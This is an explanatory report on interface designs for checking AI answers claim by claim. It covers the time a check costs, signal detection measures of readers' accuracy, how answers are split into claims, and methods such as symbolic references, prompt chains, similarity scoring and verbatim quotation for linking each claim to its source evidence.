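# Interfaces for checking AI answers claim by claim

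## What a claim check costs and what counts as improvement

Chatbots and AI search engines answer questions in prose written by a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns in its training data. The model can write false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief without noticing that a language model had invented six of its case citations.

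Readers must largely catch such errors themselves. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), of the Australian research agency CSIRO, point out that policies on AI use in law, research and health care make the person who uses an answer responsible for its accuracy. To help with checking, Perplexity and Google link to the pages behind an answer, and Elicit, a tool that extracts data from research papers, shows passages that match what it extracted. These are simple claim-checking interfaces, displays that help a reader test an answer one statement at a time.

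A claim is a single statement in an answer that can be true or false on its own. Its evidence span is the exact stretch of source text, or the data field, that supports or contradicts it. A few paragraphs of AI text may contain 20 claims with one or two wrong, so a single verdict on the whole answer is of little use. Comparing each claim with its evidence span shows whether the answer is faithful to its source, but no layout can show whether the source itself is correct.

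### The four steps of a check

A check has four steps: choose the claim, find the passage, compare the two, and decide. The test materials of Irons and colleagues provide an example. One source article describes a scheme in Scotland to protect the capercaillie, a large grouse that nests on the ground, by leaving out carrion for predators to eat instead of eggs. According to the article, the feeding cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised chicks per hen by 130%. The researchers had a language model write a plausible but wrong version, in which breeding success rose by 35% and predator sightings fell by 70%.

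A reader who sees the wrong version must first pick out the breeding claim as worth checking. She then opens the article to find the matching passage. A search for "35%" finds nothing, so she tries "chicks" and finds the right sentence. She compares the numbers and judges whether the answer means chicks per hen by "breeding success". Finally, she rejects the claim.

The claim about sightings could take much longer to check. If the article never counts sightings, there is no evidence span to link to, and the reader can confirm that only by going through the whole text. Some of the slowest checks are therefore on claims with no source at all.

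Five interface designs each shorten some part of this work.

| Design | What the reader gets | Step it shortens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source highlighting | Colour on the sentences in the source that bear on a claim | Finding, once the source is open |
| Inline quotation | The source's own wording inside or directly under the answer, with no click | Finding, and some of the comparing |
| Linked evidence | A connection that leads from a claim to its evidence span | Finding |
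| Flag | A mark on claims that are more likely than others to be wrong | Choosing |
| Side-by-side view | The answer and the source text in adjacent panels | Comparing |

Designers often combine a side panel with highlighting. Clicking a claim can scroll the panel beside the answer to a highlighted sentence, so the reader doesn't have to search for it or switch windows.

The table leaves out the last step, deciding. Irons and colleagues borrow a distinction from automation research between automating information gathering and automating the decision. Highlighting, quotation, links and adjacent panels automate the gathering and leave the decision to the reader. Flags are harder to classify. In principle they only direct attention, but if a reader rejects a flagged claim without opening the source, or accepts an unflagged one because it has no flag, the decision has in effect been automated.

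### What a full check costs

The time a check takes is roughly

time = claims the reader checks × (time to find the evidence + time to compare it)

The formula leaves out choosing and deciding, which probably take seconds. To illustrate it with invented figures, suppose an answer has 20 claims, and a reader with only the source document needs 60 seconds to find each passage and 20 seconds to compare it with the claim. The full check takes 20 × 80 = 1,600 seconds, or nearly 27 minutes. If linked evidence cuts the finding time to 5 seconds, the check takes 20 × 25 = 500 seconds, a little over 8 minutes. For someone who could have done the task by hand in 25 minutes, the first check takes more time than the AI saved, while the second leaves about two thirds of the saving.

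In the linked version, comparing takes 400 of the 500 seconds, so an instant link could save only another 100. To save more, the reader has to compare faster or check fewer claims. With flags, the reader can check just the five flagged claims, which takes 125 seconds with links, but will miss any error in the other 15.

Many readers do not have 8 minutes either. In five minutes, a reader can check three claims and most of a fourth without links, or 12 with them. If he uses all five minutes, the links save him no time but let him check more claims. Another reader may use the links to check her usual three claims and stop sooner. The same design can therefore produce a better check or just a shorter one, depending on how the reader uses the time it frees.

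The time it takes to find a source also depends on where the reader is. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of the work people do to make AI usable, lists intermittent connections, paywalled journals and the price of mobile data among the things that make checking slower and more expensive. It also distinguishes whether people verify at all from how many sources they consult when they do. Making checks faster or less expensive might change either one.

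*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) draws on behavioural economics to propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain, so help should make a difference only when it saves them enough effort. A link to a one-paragraph source saves the reader almost none, and the framework predicts about as much uncritical acceptance with the link as without it. For a claim that rests on one line of a 60-page report, the same kind of link could save enough effort to make checking worthwhile.

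It is harder for a designer to increase the benefit a reader expects from a check than to reduce the effort it takes. A reader who is sure that the answer is right sees no point in even a five-second check. The paper on *VArify* (2026), a tool for verifying AI answers in food science, starts from the premise that making evidence available does not ensure that anyone scrutinises it, and adds that citations can leave readers with a lot of source material to review.

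### What readers do and what they report

Saving time is one kind of improvement. The other kinds need separate names because researchers measure them differently, and one can occur without the others.

Error detection is the share of wrong claims that readers reject. A false alarm is a correct claim that a reader rejects. Measuring either requires knowing in advance which claims are wrong, so experimenters often put mistakes into the answers (planted errors). Irons and colleagues did this with the capercaillie article and two others, making an average of 30% of the answers wrong.

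Reliance is what readers do with an answer, whether they accept, edit or reject it. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is an action, not a feeling, and they also count handing a decision to an AI system that should not have had it. For a reader who can only accept or reject, overreliance means failing to detect an error, so someone who catches 80% of the wrong claims over-relies on the other 20%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, calls the opposite failure under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice or, for a single claim, raising a false alarm.

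The remaining two measures are self-reported. Reported confidence is how sure readers say they are of their own judgement. Irons and colleagues ask "How sure are you?" after every verdict and take an answer from 1 to 5. Trust is how reliable readers say the AI system is. Irons and colleagues measure it at the end of the session with three statements, which participants rate on a seven-point scale. Participants rate the AI's answers first and then the supporting information, so they can rate the information highly and the answers poorly.

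Trust in a system and reliance on it can differ in ordinary work. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload, so a lawyer with a deadline in an hour may accept an answer from a tool she rates poorly. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may trust a system highly without having assessed its advice, because it tends to agree with them. A rise in trust after a redesign is an improvement only if the system deserves that trust, which a trust score doesn't measure.

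Reported confidence has a similar weakness. A reader may feel more confident because there is a quotation under each claim, even if she reads none of the quotations and her verdicts don't change. Conversely, a side-by-side view may show how loosely an answer paraphrases its source, so that readers catch more errors but feel less sure of themselves.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separately record whether a participant's final answer agrees with the AI's, whether it is correct, whether the participant clicked a source, how many minutes the task took and how confident the participant felt. Agreement differs from correctness because it counts accepting a true answer and accepting a false one equally. Raees and Papangelis excluded several studies from their review because those studies measured only accuracy, agreement with the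 AI or switches to its answer, none of which shows whether the reliance was appropriate. They kept 22 papers from 729 search results.

A more refined measure compares the acceptance rate with the share of answers that are right. Since 70% of their answers were correct, Irons and colleagues treat 70% as the acceptance rate that appropriate reliance would produce. A large gap in either direction shows that readers accept far too many answers or far too few. But a reader who rejects 30% of answers at random would match the benchmark while catching only 30% of the errors, so the researchers also report accuracy on the wrong answers alone.

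### Separating discrimination from suspicion

Error detection scores can also mislead, since a reader who rejects every claim scores 100%. Signal detection theory corrects for this. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the method for any task in which a person has to tell two kinds of thing apart.

Applied to claims, the theory runs as follows. Each claim leaves the reader with some impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong claims look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors are subtle and some true statements sound odd. The reader rejects a claim when the impression passes a threshold. A hit is a wrong claim that the reader rejects, so the hit rate is the same thing as error detection, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right claims that the reader rejects. Two numbers then describe performance:

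d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Discrimination, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impressions that wrong and right claims make on the reader. At 0 the reader cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the reader's threshold for rejecting a claim. At 0 the reader favours neither response, and at higher values the reader rejects fewer claims, both right and wrong.

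A made-up case shows what the two numbers add. Two groups of readers each check the same 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong claims the group rejects (of 20) | 16 | 10 |
| Right claims the group rejects (of 80) | 8 | 2 |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Error detection | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| c | 0.2 | 1.0 |

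For group A, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c is −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. For group B, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.025) is −1.96, so d′ is 1.96 and c is 0.98. The groups are equally accurate overall, but group A detects far more errors, missing 4 wrong claims where group B misses 10. The two groups tell right from wrong almost equally well, and they differ in error detection because group B's readers want more evidence before they reject a claim.

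Redesigning B into A would have made readers more suspicious but hardly better at telling correct claims from errors. A catches six more errors than B but also raises six more false alarms, so it is still the better design whenever missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm, as is usually the case in a court brief.

The comparison changes when errors are rare. If only 5 of the 100 claims are wrong and both groups keep the same rates, A catches 4 errors and rejects 9 or 10 correct claims, for an accuracy of 89.5%. B catches 2 or 3 errors and rejects about as many correct claims, for an accuracy of 95%. A reader who accepts every claim without reading it also scores 95%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of checking when most of the answer is right.

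Stanislaw and Todorov's numerical example illustrates the same point with a suspicious observer, whose hit rate of 93% and false-alarm rate of 31% give a d′ of 2.0 and a c of −0.5. On the original 100 claims, a reader with these rates would catch about 19 of the 20 errors, reject about 25 good claims and be 74% accurate, with the same discrimination as group B.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using the method to study how well people who supervise AI detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, a study from Dresden, uses it with participants who validate information that an AI system has extracted.

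The sign of c depends on what a study counts as a hit, so anyone comparing such studies has to look that up. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same formulas to language models, defines a hit as acting when one should, so a positive c means reluctance to act. If a study of claim checking counted accepting a right claim as the hit, group A's d′ would stay at 2.12 but its c would change to −0.22. Some authors also drop the minus sign from the formula, which reverses the sign of c too.

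The measure of discrimination is independent of the threshold only if both sets of impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful, and testing it requires graded ratings, not just accept-or-reject answers. The gap between 2.1 and 2.0 in the example is therefore too small to interpret. Small numbers of errors also cause problems. A reader who catches all four planted errors has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. One correction, which Stanislaw and Todorov say works reasonably well, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong claims, and does the same for false alarms and right claims. Four out of four then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

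## Splitting an answer into claims

An AI answer arrives as paragraphs, so a claim-checking interface must first divide it into claims that a reader can check one at a time. Developers usually use a language model for this. What counts as one claim affects how long a full check takes and what share of the errors the reader catches.

In Cochran's (2026) comparison of two question-answering systems, *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, a language model split 26 answers about research papers into 466 claims. One system's answers averaged 385 words and 11.5 claims, and the other's averaged 740 words and 24.3 claims, or about one claim per 30 to 34 words. At the 25 seconds per linked check assumed earlier, checking every claim would take about 5 minutes for a shorter answer and 10 for a longer one.

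### Choosing the unit

| Unit | What it hides | Reading it demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole answer | Which statement is wrong, and how many are | One verdict, but the reader has to search the whole text for the error |
| Sentence | Which part is wrong when a sentence mixes true and false | One verdict per sentence, in the answer's own words |
| Claim | How statements connect, such as a "because" between two of them | More verdicts, often on a rewritten statement beside the original |
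| Phrase | Whether a correct number or name is attached to the right thing | A few words, plus the sentence around them |

A phrase alone is rarely enough to judge whether a source supports an answer. For example, "130%" may appear in both but refer to different things. Phrases are more useful as pointers within a larger unit, as when an interface bolds the words that determine whether a claim is supported.

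The main choice is between sentences and claims. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, tested software that estimates which parts of a long answer are likely to be false, and found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. *CLATTER* (2025), a paper on detecting unsupported AI text, suggests that smaller units might help because longer ones need more evidence, which makes it harder to decide whether the source supports them. Both papers study automated judgements, so they don't show whether claims are also a good unit for people checking answers.

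### One sentence, two claims

In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use an example to show what a sentence can hide. Their tool, Summary Verification Space, displays an AI summary next to its source documents, in this case eight news articles about Hurricane Harvey. According to one summary sentence, Harvey intensified rapidly over unusually warm Gulf of Mexico water, with heat reaching deep below the surface, and came ashore near Rockport, Texas, as a Category 5 storm with winds of 130 mph.

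A language model splits the sentence into two claims. The tool then retrieves passages for each claim (see the next section), and a model labels the claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence.

| Claim | What the articles report | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harvey intensified rapidly over unusually warm, deeply heated Gulf water | Rapid intensification over water that was warmer than normal, with deep warm layers | Supported |
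| Harvey made landfall near Rockport as a Category 5 storm with 130 mph winds | Category 4 at landfall near Rockport | Contradicted |

A single mark on the whole sentence would mislead the reader or give her too little information. A green mark would lead her to accept the wrong category. If the mark is red and she rejects the sentence, she catches the error but also rejects the correct claim about the intensification. An amber mark for "partly supported" doesn't show her which part to check. Summary Verification Space colours the sentence with a gradient in proportion to how its claims are labelled. Half green and half red shows that something is wrong, but the reader has to open the sentence to find out that the error is in the landfall claim.

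Even the landfall claim could be split further, since it contains a place, a category and a wind speed. The passages that contradict the category confirm the place. The wind speed is probably right too, because 130 mph is the minimum for Category 4 on the Saffir–Simpson scale and Category 5 starts at 157 mph. The red label therefore covers the wrong category and two details that are probably correct.

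### Five criteria for a claim

PaperTrail (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) is a tool that answers researchers' questions about scientific papers and compares the claims in its answers with those in the papers. Its extraction prompt guides where to split text by requiring every claim to meet five criteria. The examples below that break these criteria are invented and use the capercaillie article from the previous section.

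| Criterion | Meaning | A claim that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic | Makes a single assertion | "Feeding cut nest predation to 22% and raised chicks per hen by 130%." |
| Faithful | Keeps the meaning of the text it comes from and adds nothing | "Feeding ended nest predation," when the text has a fall to 22% |
| Decontextualised | Makes sense on its own | "It raised chicks per hen by 130%." |
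| Verifiable | States something that evidence could confirm or refute | "Feeding the predators is an elegant idea." |
| Declarative | Is a statement, not a question or a description of methods | "Could feeding protect other ground-nesting birds?" |

The first three criteria follow Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SciClaimHunt*, a large collection of scientific claims for training verification software. The other two draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. Martin-Boyle and colleagues write that human annotation validated the criteria, with agreement of 0.69 to 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kumar and colleagues measured whether four annotators gave similar scores to 100 claims. High agreement shows that people can apply a criterion consistently, but not that claims which meet it are easier to check. The annotators scored fluency, atomicity, decontextualisation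 and faithfulness, so the figures don't cover "verifiable" or "declarative".

The ban on descriptions of methods could let errors go unchecked in an interface. "The researchers left out carrion for predators" describes a procedure, but it is also a factual claim that an answer could get wrong. An extractor that follows the rule strictly would skip it, so the interface wouldn't prompt the reader to check it.

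Atomicity also has no natural stopping point. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) use the example of a sentence about California and New York banning plastic bags. It splits into a claim about each state, but an extractor could go on to produce "California exists". They dropped atomicity from their evaluation, partly because earlier studies had found that it doesn't consistently improve fact-checking. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a paper on answering questions from conflicting documents, uses a more practical rule in its extraction prompt, which is to split a conjunction when its parts could receive different verdicts. Under that rule, the extractor should split the Harvey landfall example but has no reason to produce "California exists".

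All five criteria apply to one claim at a time, so a list can be bad even if every claim in it passes. *CREDENCE* (2026), a framework for splitting sentences, adds requirements for the list as a whole. Together the claims must cover the sentence and mention everyone and everything it names, and no two may be near-paraphrases.

### How well PaperTrail extracts claims

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested their extraction prompt on two sets of text that already had reference claims. The first was 50 paragraphs from SciClaimHunt, where a language model had written the reference claims. The second was 50 biomedical abstracts from BioClaimDetect, where human annotators had marked whole sentences as claims. Software converted each claim into a numerical representation of its meaning and counted two claims as a match when their similarity exceeded 0.9 out of 1.

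| Test set | Precision (extracted claims that match a reference claim) | Recall (reference claims that the extractor found) | F1 (combined score) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciClaimHunt | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| BioClaimDetect | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The precision scores are probably too low. One marked sentence in BioClaimDetect may contain three claims, and an extractor that finds all three can lose points for it. The researchers checked the unmatched claims by hand and found that most were valid. They attribute the low recall on SciClaimHunt to noise in the machine-written references, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

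The results are less informative about the errors a reader cares about. A similarity score can be high for two sentences that differ by one digit, so an extractor that turned Category 5 into Category 4 might still get credit for a match. The test texts were also passages from research papers, not AI answers. PaperTrail uses a modified version of the prompt for answers, and the evaluation didn't measure how often that version drops or distorts a claim.

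### How splitting goes wrong

Splitting an answer into claims often drops its hedges. *EvoTrustRAG* uses a prompt that excludes hedges unless they assert a fact themselves. Suppose an answer says that feeding predators may help other ground-nesting birds, and the article is equally cautious. Without "may", the claim goes further than the article, and the reader rejects it even though the answer was right. Losing an attribution can instead hide an error. If an answer credits the researchers with a doubt that their critics raised, and the extractor keeps only the doubt, the article appears to support the claim. Xu and colleagues require their extractor to preserve both hedges and attributions.

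Pronouns cause problems whether or not the extractor replaces them. If the extractor leaves "it raised chicks per hen" unchanged, the reader has to go back to the answer to find out what "it" was. *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which describes a method for summarising several documents, warns that filling in missing subjects can insert the wrong ones, so its extractor stores a word-for-word quotation with every claim. PaperTrail similarly records the exact stretches of the answer that express each claim, so the interface can highlight them in place. Seeing the original words lets a reader spot a wrong replacement, but only if she compares them with the claim.

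A claim can also be grammatically complete but missing context from the original answer. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own, but a fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation of health care and reject the claim, although the original sentence was correct. This kind of error may be noticeable only after the evidence has been retrieved.

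Claimify, a claim extraction method, puts any context it has inferred in square brackets so readers can see what the answer didn't state. To avoid inventing a meaning, it extracts nothing from a sentence it cannot interpret, such as one that says "they" will update "the policy" when both terms are unclear. An interface needs to give these skipped sentences their own mark, because readers could otherwise assume that a sentence without a warning is fine.

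An extractor may even correct the answer's errors. If an answer calls Harvey a Category 5 storm, the extractor might write "Category 4", the correct category, in the claim. The claim would then pass the check while the error stayed in the answer. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tries to prevent this with a prompt that requires the extractor to copy claims exactly, however implausible they look. But an extractor that may not rephrase anything will struggle to replace a pronoun with the name it refers to.

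An excess of trivial claims is easier to notice, because it makes the list tedious. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The share of checkable content is the proportion of the answers' verifiable details that the claims captured, and the share of uncheckable content is the proportion of opinions and other unverifiable material that the claims explicitly included. The last column applies the 25-second check to the average answer.

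| Method | Claims extracted | Checkable content captured | Uncheckable content included | Approximate time for a full check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 56% | 3% | 8 minutes |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 88% | 11% | 13 minutes |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 87% | 74% | 24 minutes |
| DnD | 27,717 | 92% | 81% | 29 minutes |

VeriScore's list is the quickest to check but misses nearly half of the checkable content. DnD captures the most, but its list is more than twice as long as Claimify's, and about 11% of its claims don't follow from the answer. Claimify does best overall, but its developers ran the comparison, using one collection of answers and a language model for most of the scoring.

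Capping the number of claims is a simple way to keep the list short. The extractor in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* stops at four claims per sentence or ten in total, whichever is lower, so every answer of three or more sentences has a limit of ten. Both systems that Cochran studied averaged more than ten claims per answer, and this cap would have removed more than half of the claims from the longer answers. That may be acceptable for an automatic score, but a reader who has checked all ten claims could believe that she has checked the whole answer.

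### Finding what the answer leaves out

Even a perfect list of an answer's claims doesn't show what the answer left out. If an answer about the capercaillie scheme reports the fall in nest predation but not the rise in chicks per hen, a reader can confirm every claim on the list and still not learn that the number of chicks per hen rose. To find the omission, the reader also needs a list of the claims in the source.

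PaperTrail builds that second list before anyone asks a question. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracts claims from each paper, paragraph by paragraph, using the same five criteria and ten worked examples in the prompt. When a researcher asks a question, software selects the paper claims most similar to the question, and the model keeps the relevant ones. The model then matches each claim in the answer with any paper claim that makes the same assertion. Matched paper claims appear on teal cards under "Claims included in answer", and unmatched ones appear on red cards under "Claims omitted from answer". A bar above the cards shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

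A red card doesn't necessarily mean the answer is flawed. PaperTrail limits its answers to 300 words, and the sources in its user study were four papers of 11 to 16 pages each, so an answer has to leave out most of what they contain. The reader still has to decide which omissions matter.

Mistakes in extracting claims from the papers also affect both kinds of warning. If the extractor misses a claim in a paper, that claim can never appear as an omission, and an answer that correctly repeats it may look unsupported because it has nothing to match. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that users can't easily tell whether a claim looks unsupported because the model made an error or because the source material has gaps. The extra steps also take time. A new question took about 90 seconds on average, longer than three linked checks, mostly because the model calls have to run one after another.

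Summary Verification Space helps readers find topics that a summary omits. It can arrange the source documents on a map, with similar ones close together, and place each summary sentence near the documents that support it. Xu and colleagues demonstrate this with 60 news articles, half on business and half on science. The summary sentences cluster around the business articles, while a group of 26 articles on dark matter and scramjet engines has no summary sentences nearby. A reader can see in a few seconds that the summary skipped a subject, without reading the claims from all 60 articles. The map is much less useful for finding an omission within a subject the summary covers, such as the missing rise in chicks per hen, because the summary's sentences would already be beside the right article.

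## Linking each claim to its evidence

An interface that has split an answer into claims still needs an evidence span for each one. Developers find it in four main ways.

| Method | How the link comes about | Best suited to | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbolic reference | The model writes the name of a data field, and a program fills in the value | Tables and other structured data | The words around the value have no link |
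| Prompt chain | A model reads the finished answer and picks a source passage for each claim | Sources short enough for a model to read in full | The model may pick the wrong passage, or only part of the right one |
| Similarity and word overlap | Software scores every source sentence against the claim and keeps the high scorers | Large collections of documents | A high score can mean a shared topic without agreement |
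| Verbatim quotation | The model copies its evidence, and a program confirms that the words are in the source | Any text | A genuine quotation can be irrelevant |

Prompt chains and similarity scores work on a finished answer, while the model usually produces symbolic references and quotations as it writes. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe the drawbacks of each approach in *VeriCite*. A model that cites as it writes needs either training on many annotated examples or a prompt with a few, and the results of prompting depend heavily on the examples. Adding links afterwards works even with a model that cannot cite, but the software has to work out which passage fits each claim.

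### Symbolic references

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, developed a method called SymGen for answers that draw on structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game. It has three steps:

1. The model receives the data as named fields with values, together with an instruction to write field names in place of the values. Where it would have written "Portland", it writes `{{visitor.city}}`.
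2. A program replaces every field name with the value from the data.
3. The interface keeps the connection. When the reader hovers over "Portland" or a score, a tooltip describes the field and the matching entry lights up in the table.

The model never types the value, so it cannot miscopy it. It can also write a reference that does a calculation. In one game in the researchers' data, Miami scored 22 and 27 points in the first two quarters, and a reference that adds the two fields prints 49 and still links to both.

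A reference to a field that doesn't exist prints as "undefined", and a badly formed one can wipe out the whole answer. In the researchers' tests on biographies, obituaries and basketball summaries, missing values affected at most 4% of the outputs. Using field references can also make the answers worse. On 32 finance questions, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary prose but only 21 with references, while GPT-4 went from 30 to 28. Both models are now old, and the drop is probably smaller for newer ones.

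A reference can be wrong even when the text is right. If two players both scored 12 points, the sentence is correct whichever player's field the model references, but the tooltip may lead to the wrong one. Three of the researchers checked the references in 20 basketball summaries by hand. GPT-3.5 picked the right field 99.8% of the time and GPT-4 99.5%. A simple program that searched the finished text for each value and linked every occurrence to that field was right only 35% to 46% of the time, because the same number appears in many places in a table with hundreds of fields.

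### Whether SymGen's links help readers catch errors

To test the links on readers, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online and showed each four basketball summaries beside the statistics, two with references and two without. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing a planted error, which the researchers made by replacing a reference with another whose value differed by no more than 2. Participants judged whether the summary as a whole matched the table while a timer ran, and they earned extra pay for correct answers.

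They were equally likely to find the errors with and without the references. The other measures all favoured the references.

| Measure | With references | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per summary | 1.98 | 2.50 |
| Reported confidence (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease of deciding (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.63 |

The links cut checking time by about 20%, or half a minute per summary. Readers felt slightly surer but were not right more often. However, the study was small and could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points in error detection. Each person checked two summaries per condition, and about half the summaries contained errors, so there were only around 60 verdicts on faulty summaries in each condition.

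The references should have made the planted errors easier to catch. In one practice example, the text credits Stephen Curry with 38 points when he scored 37. The tooltip over the 38 labels it as his team's three-point percentage, so a reader could catch the mistake without looking at the table. One explanation for the equal accuracy is that people who are paid for correct answers check thoroughly either way, and the links only save them the search. This fits one participant's comment that they could still compare the data without the annotations, but took longer to find each item.

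SymGen's real errors would mostly be wrong words beside correct numbers, such as "narrowly" describing a 20-point win, because the model almost always names the right field. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around a correct reference can be false. Hovering over the score doesn't reveal that kind of error unless the reader also thinks about the adverb.

### A chain of prompts

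Most sources are prose, which has no field names to cite. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, mention SymGen as a similar earlier design and apply the idea to summaries of medical notes. They send GPT-4 three prompts in a row:

1. Summarise the note briefly and without jargon for a reader who isn't an expert.
2. Split the summary into claims that are as small as possible and together cover almost all of it.
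3. Match each claim with passages in the note.

The interface colours each claim that matches a passage in the note, and hovering over the claim highlights that passage. A claim with no match stays uncoloured, which is a sign that the note may not contain it.

Physicians who specialise in clinical informatics reviewed 159 of these links from 10 notes.

| Verdict | Links | Share | Typical cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
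| Fully correct | 129 | 81% | |
| Slightly off | 18 | 11% | The claim has drifted from the passage's meaning, such as "sore throat and cough" for rhinopharyngitis, which often but not always causes both |
| Wrong | 12 | 8% | The summary contains a false statement, or the link leaves out part of the evidence |

At these rates, a reader who opens 12 links will find about two that are not fully correct. Some of these could still be useful, because a link from a false claim to the most closely related passage may show the reader the contradiction. For example, a summary might mention additional tests for blood pressure when the note records the condition as stable. An incomplete link is harder to notice because nothing on the screen shows that the note contains a second relevant sentence.

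Having experts correct the links in advance is slow. Kambhamettu and colleagues found that physicians needed 10 to 25 minutes to validate a typical 150-word summary against a 300-word note. With about 16 links per note, that is 40 to 95 seconds per link, including the time to propose corrections. A hospital might accept this delay for a document that many patients will read, but it is too long for a chatbot that answers on demand. The next section describes how the researchers tested the links with patients.

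### Similarity and word overlap

When the sources are dozens of articles, a cheaper method is to score every source sentence against the claim. Xu and colleagues do this in Summary Verification Space, the tool in the hurricane example. For a claim c and a source sentence s, they compute two scores:

similarity(c, s) = cos(e(c), e(s))

overlap(c, s) = |Token(c) ∩ Token(s)| / |Token(c)|

Here e turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning an identical direction. Token gives the set of words in a sentence, so the overlap is the share of the claim's words that also occur in the source sentence. The tool keeps a source sentence if either score passes its threshold.

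The tool uses both word overlap and similarity scores because each can find matches the other might miss. Suppose the claim is "Feeding raised chicks per hen by 130%" and a source sentence reads "The number of chicks per hen rose by 130%." The source contains five of the claim's seven words ("chicks", "per", "hen", "by" and "130%"), so the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. Another source sentence, "Broods more than doubled in size," shares no words with the claim, so only the similarity score can find it. Overlap helps match names and figures, which may have little effect on similarity scores.

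Neither score measures whether the claim is true. If the answer says 35% instead of 130%, the overlap falls only to 4/7, or 0.57, so the sentence would still pass a threshold of 0.5. It should pass, because the reader needs it to catch the error, but another step has to decide whether the sentence confirms the claim.

In Summary Verification Space, a language model makes that decision. It reads the claim with all the retrieved sentences and chooses one of three labels:

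| Label | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Supports | The retrieved sentences, taken together, are enough to confirm the claim |
| Contradicts | The retrieved sentences refute the claim or some important part of it |
| Insufficient evidence | The retrieved sentences are not enough to confirm or refute the whole claim |

The label "insufficient evidence" reflects only what the search retrieved. If the thresholds are too strict, the search may miss the decisive sentence in the sources, and the reader sees the same label as for an invented claim. If they are too loose, the model and the reader have to sort through irrelevant sentences. Qian and colleagues consider the difficulty of setting thresholds the main limitation of similarity scores, which take little computation.

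An alternative to similarity scores is an entailment model, a program trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Qian and colleagues describe such models as more accurate but weak when a statement needs several sources. Xu and colleagues reduce that problem by giving their model all the evidence at once, though they caution that links and labels vary with the quality of the model.

Developers can also run the check before the reader sees the answer. In VeriCite, an entailment model tests each statement in a draft answer against the passages it cites, and the system deletes the statements that fail. This should leave the reader with fewer bad links to check, but it can delete a correct statement without the reader knowing.

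### Verbatim quotation

A model can also quote the words it relies on, and a program can then search the source for that exact string. If the program finds it, the interface highlights the words in the source. If not, the model has altered or invented the quotation, and the interface can withhold it or warn the reader.

The match has to tolerate differences that don't matter, such as line breaks, curly quotation marks and words that a PDF hyphenates at the end of a line. Tolerating more than that is risky, because a program that accepts any quotation with 95% of its characters in place would accept a 60-character quotation in which 35% has become 85%. Very short quotations match in too many places, which is why the simple search in the SymGen test so often linked a number to the wrong field.

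Some developer tools return quotations directly. Anthropic sells a citation feature for its Claude models that splits the developer's documents into sentences and passes them to the model with the question. The model writes its citations in a standard format, and Anthropic says software then converts them into the quoted text and its position, so a program supplies the content, as in SymGen. Anthropic also says the feature never returns a location outside the supplied documents. In the company's own tests, it found more of the right passages and fewer wrong ones than prompts that ask for citations.

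Anthropic lists three document types, which determine how precisely an interface can highlight the evidence.

| Document type | Smallest unit the model can cite | Position that comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | A sentence | Character positions |
| PDF | A sentence | Page number |
| Custom content | Whatever block the developer supplies | Block number |

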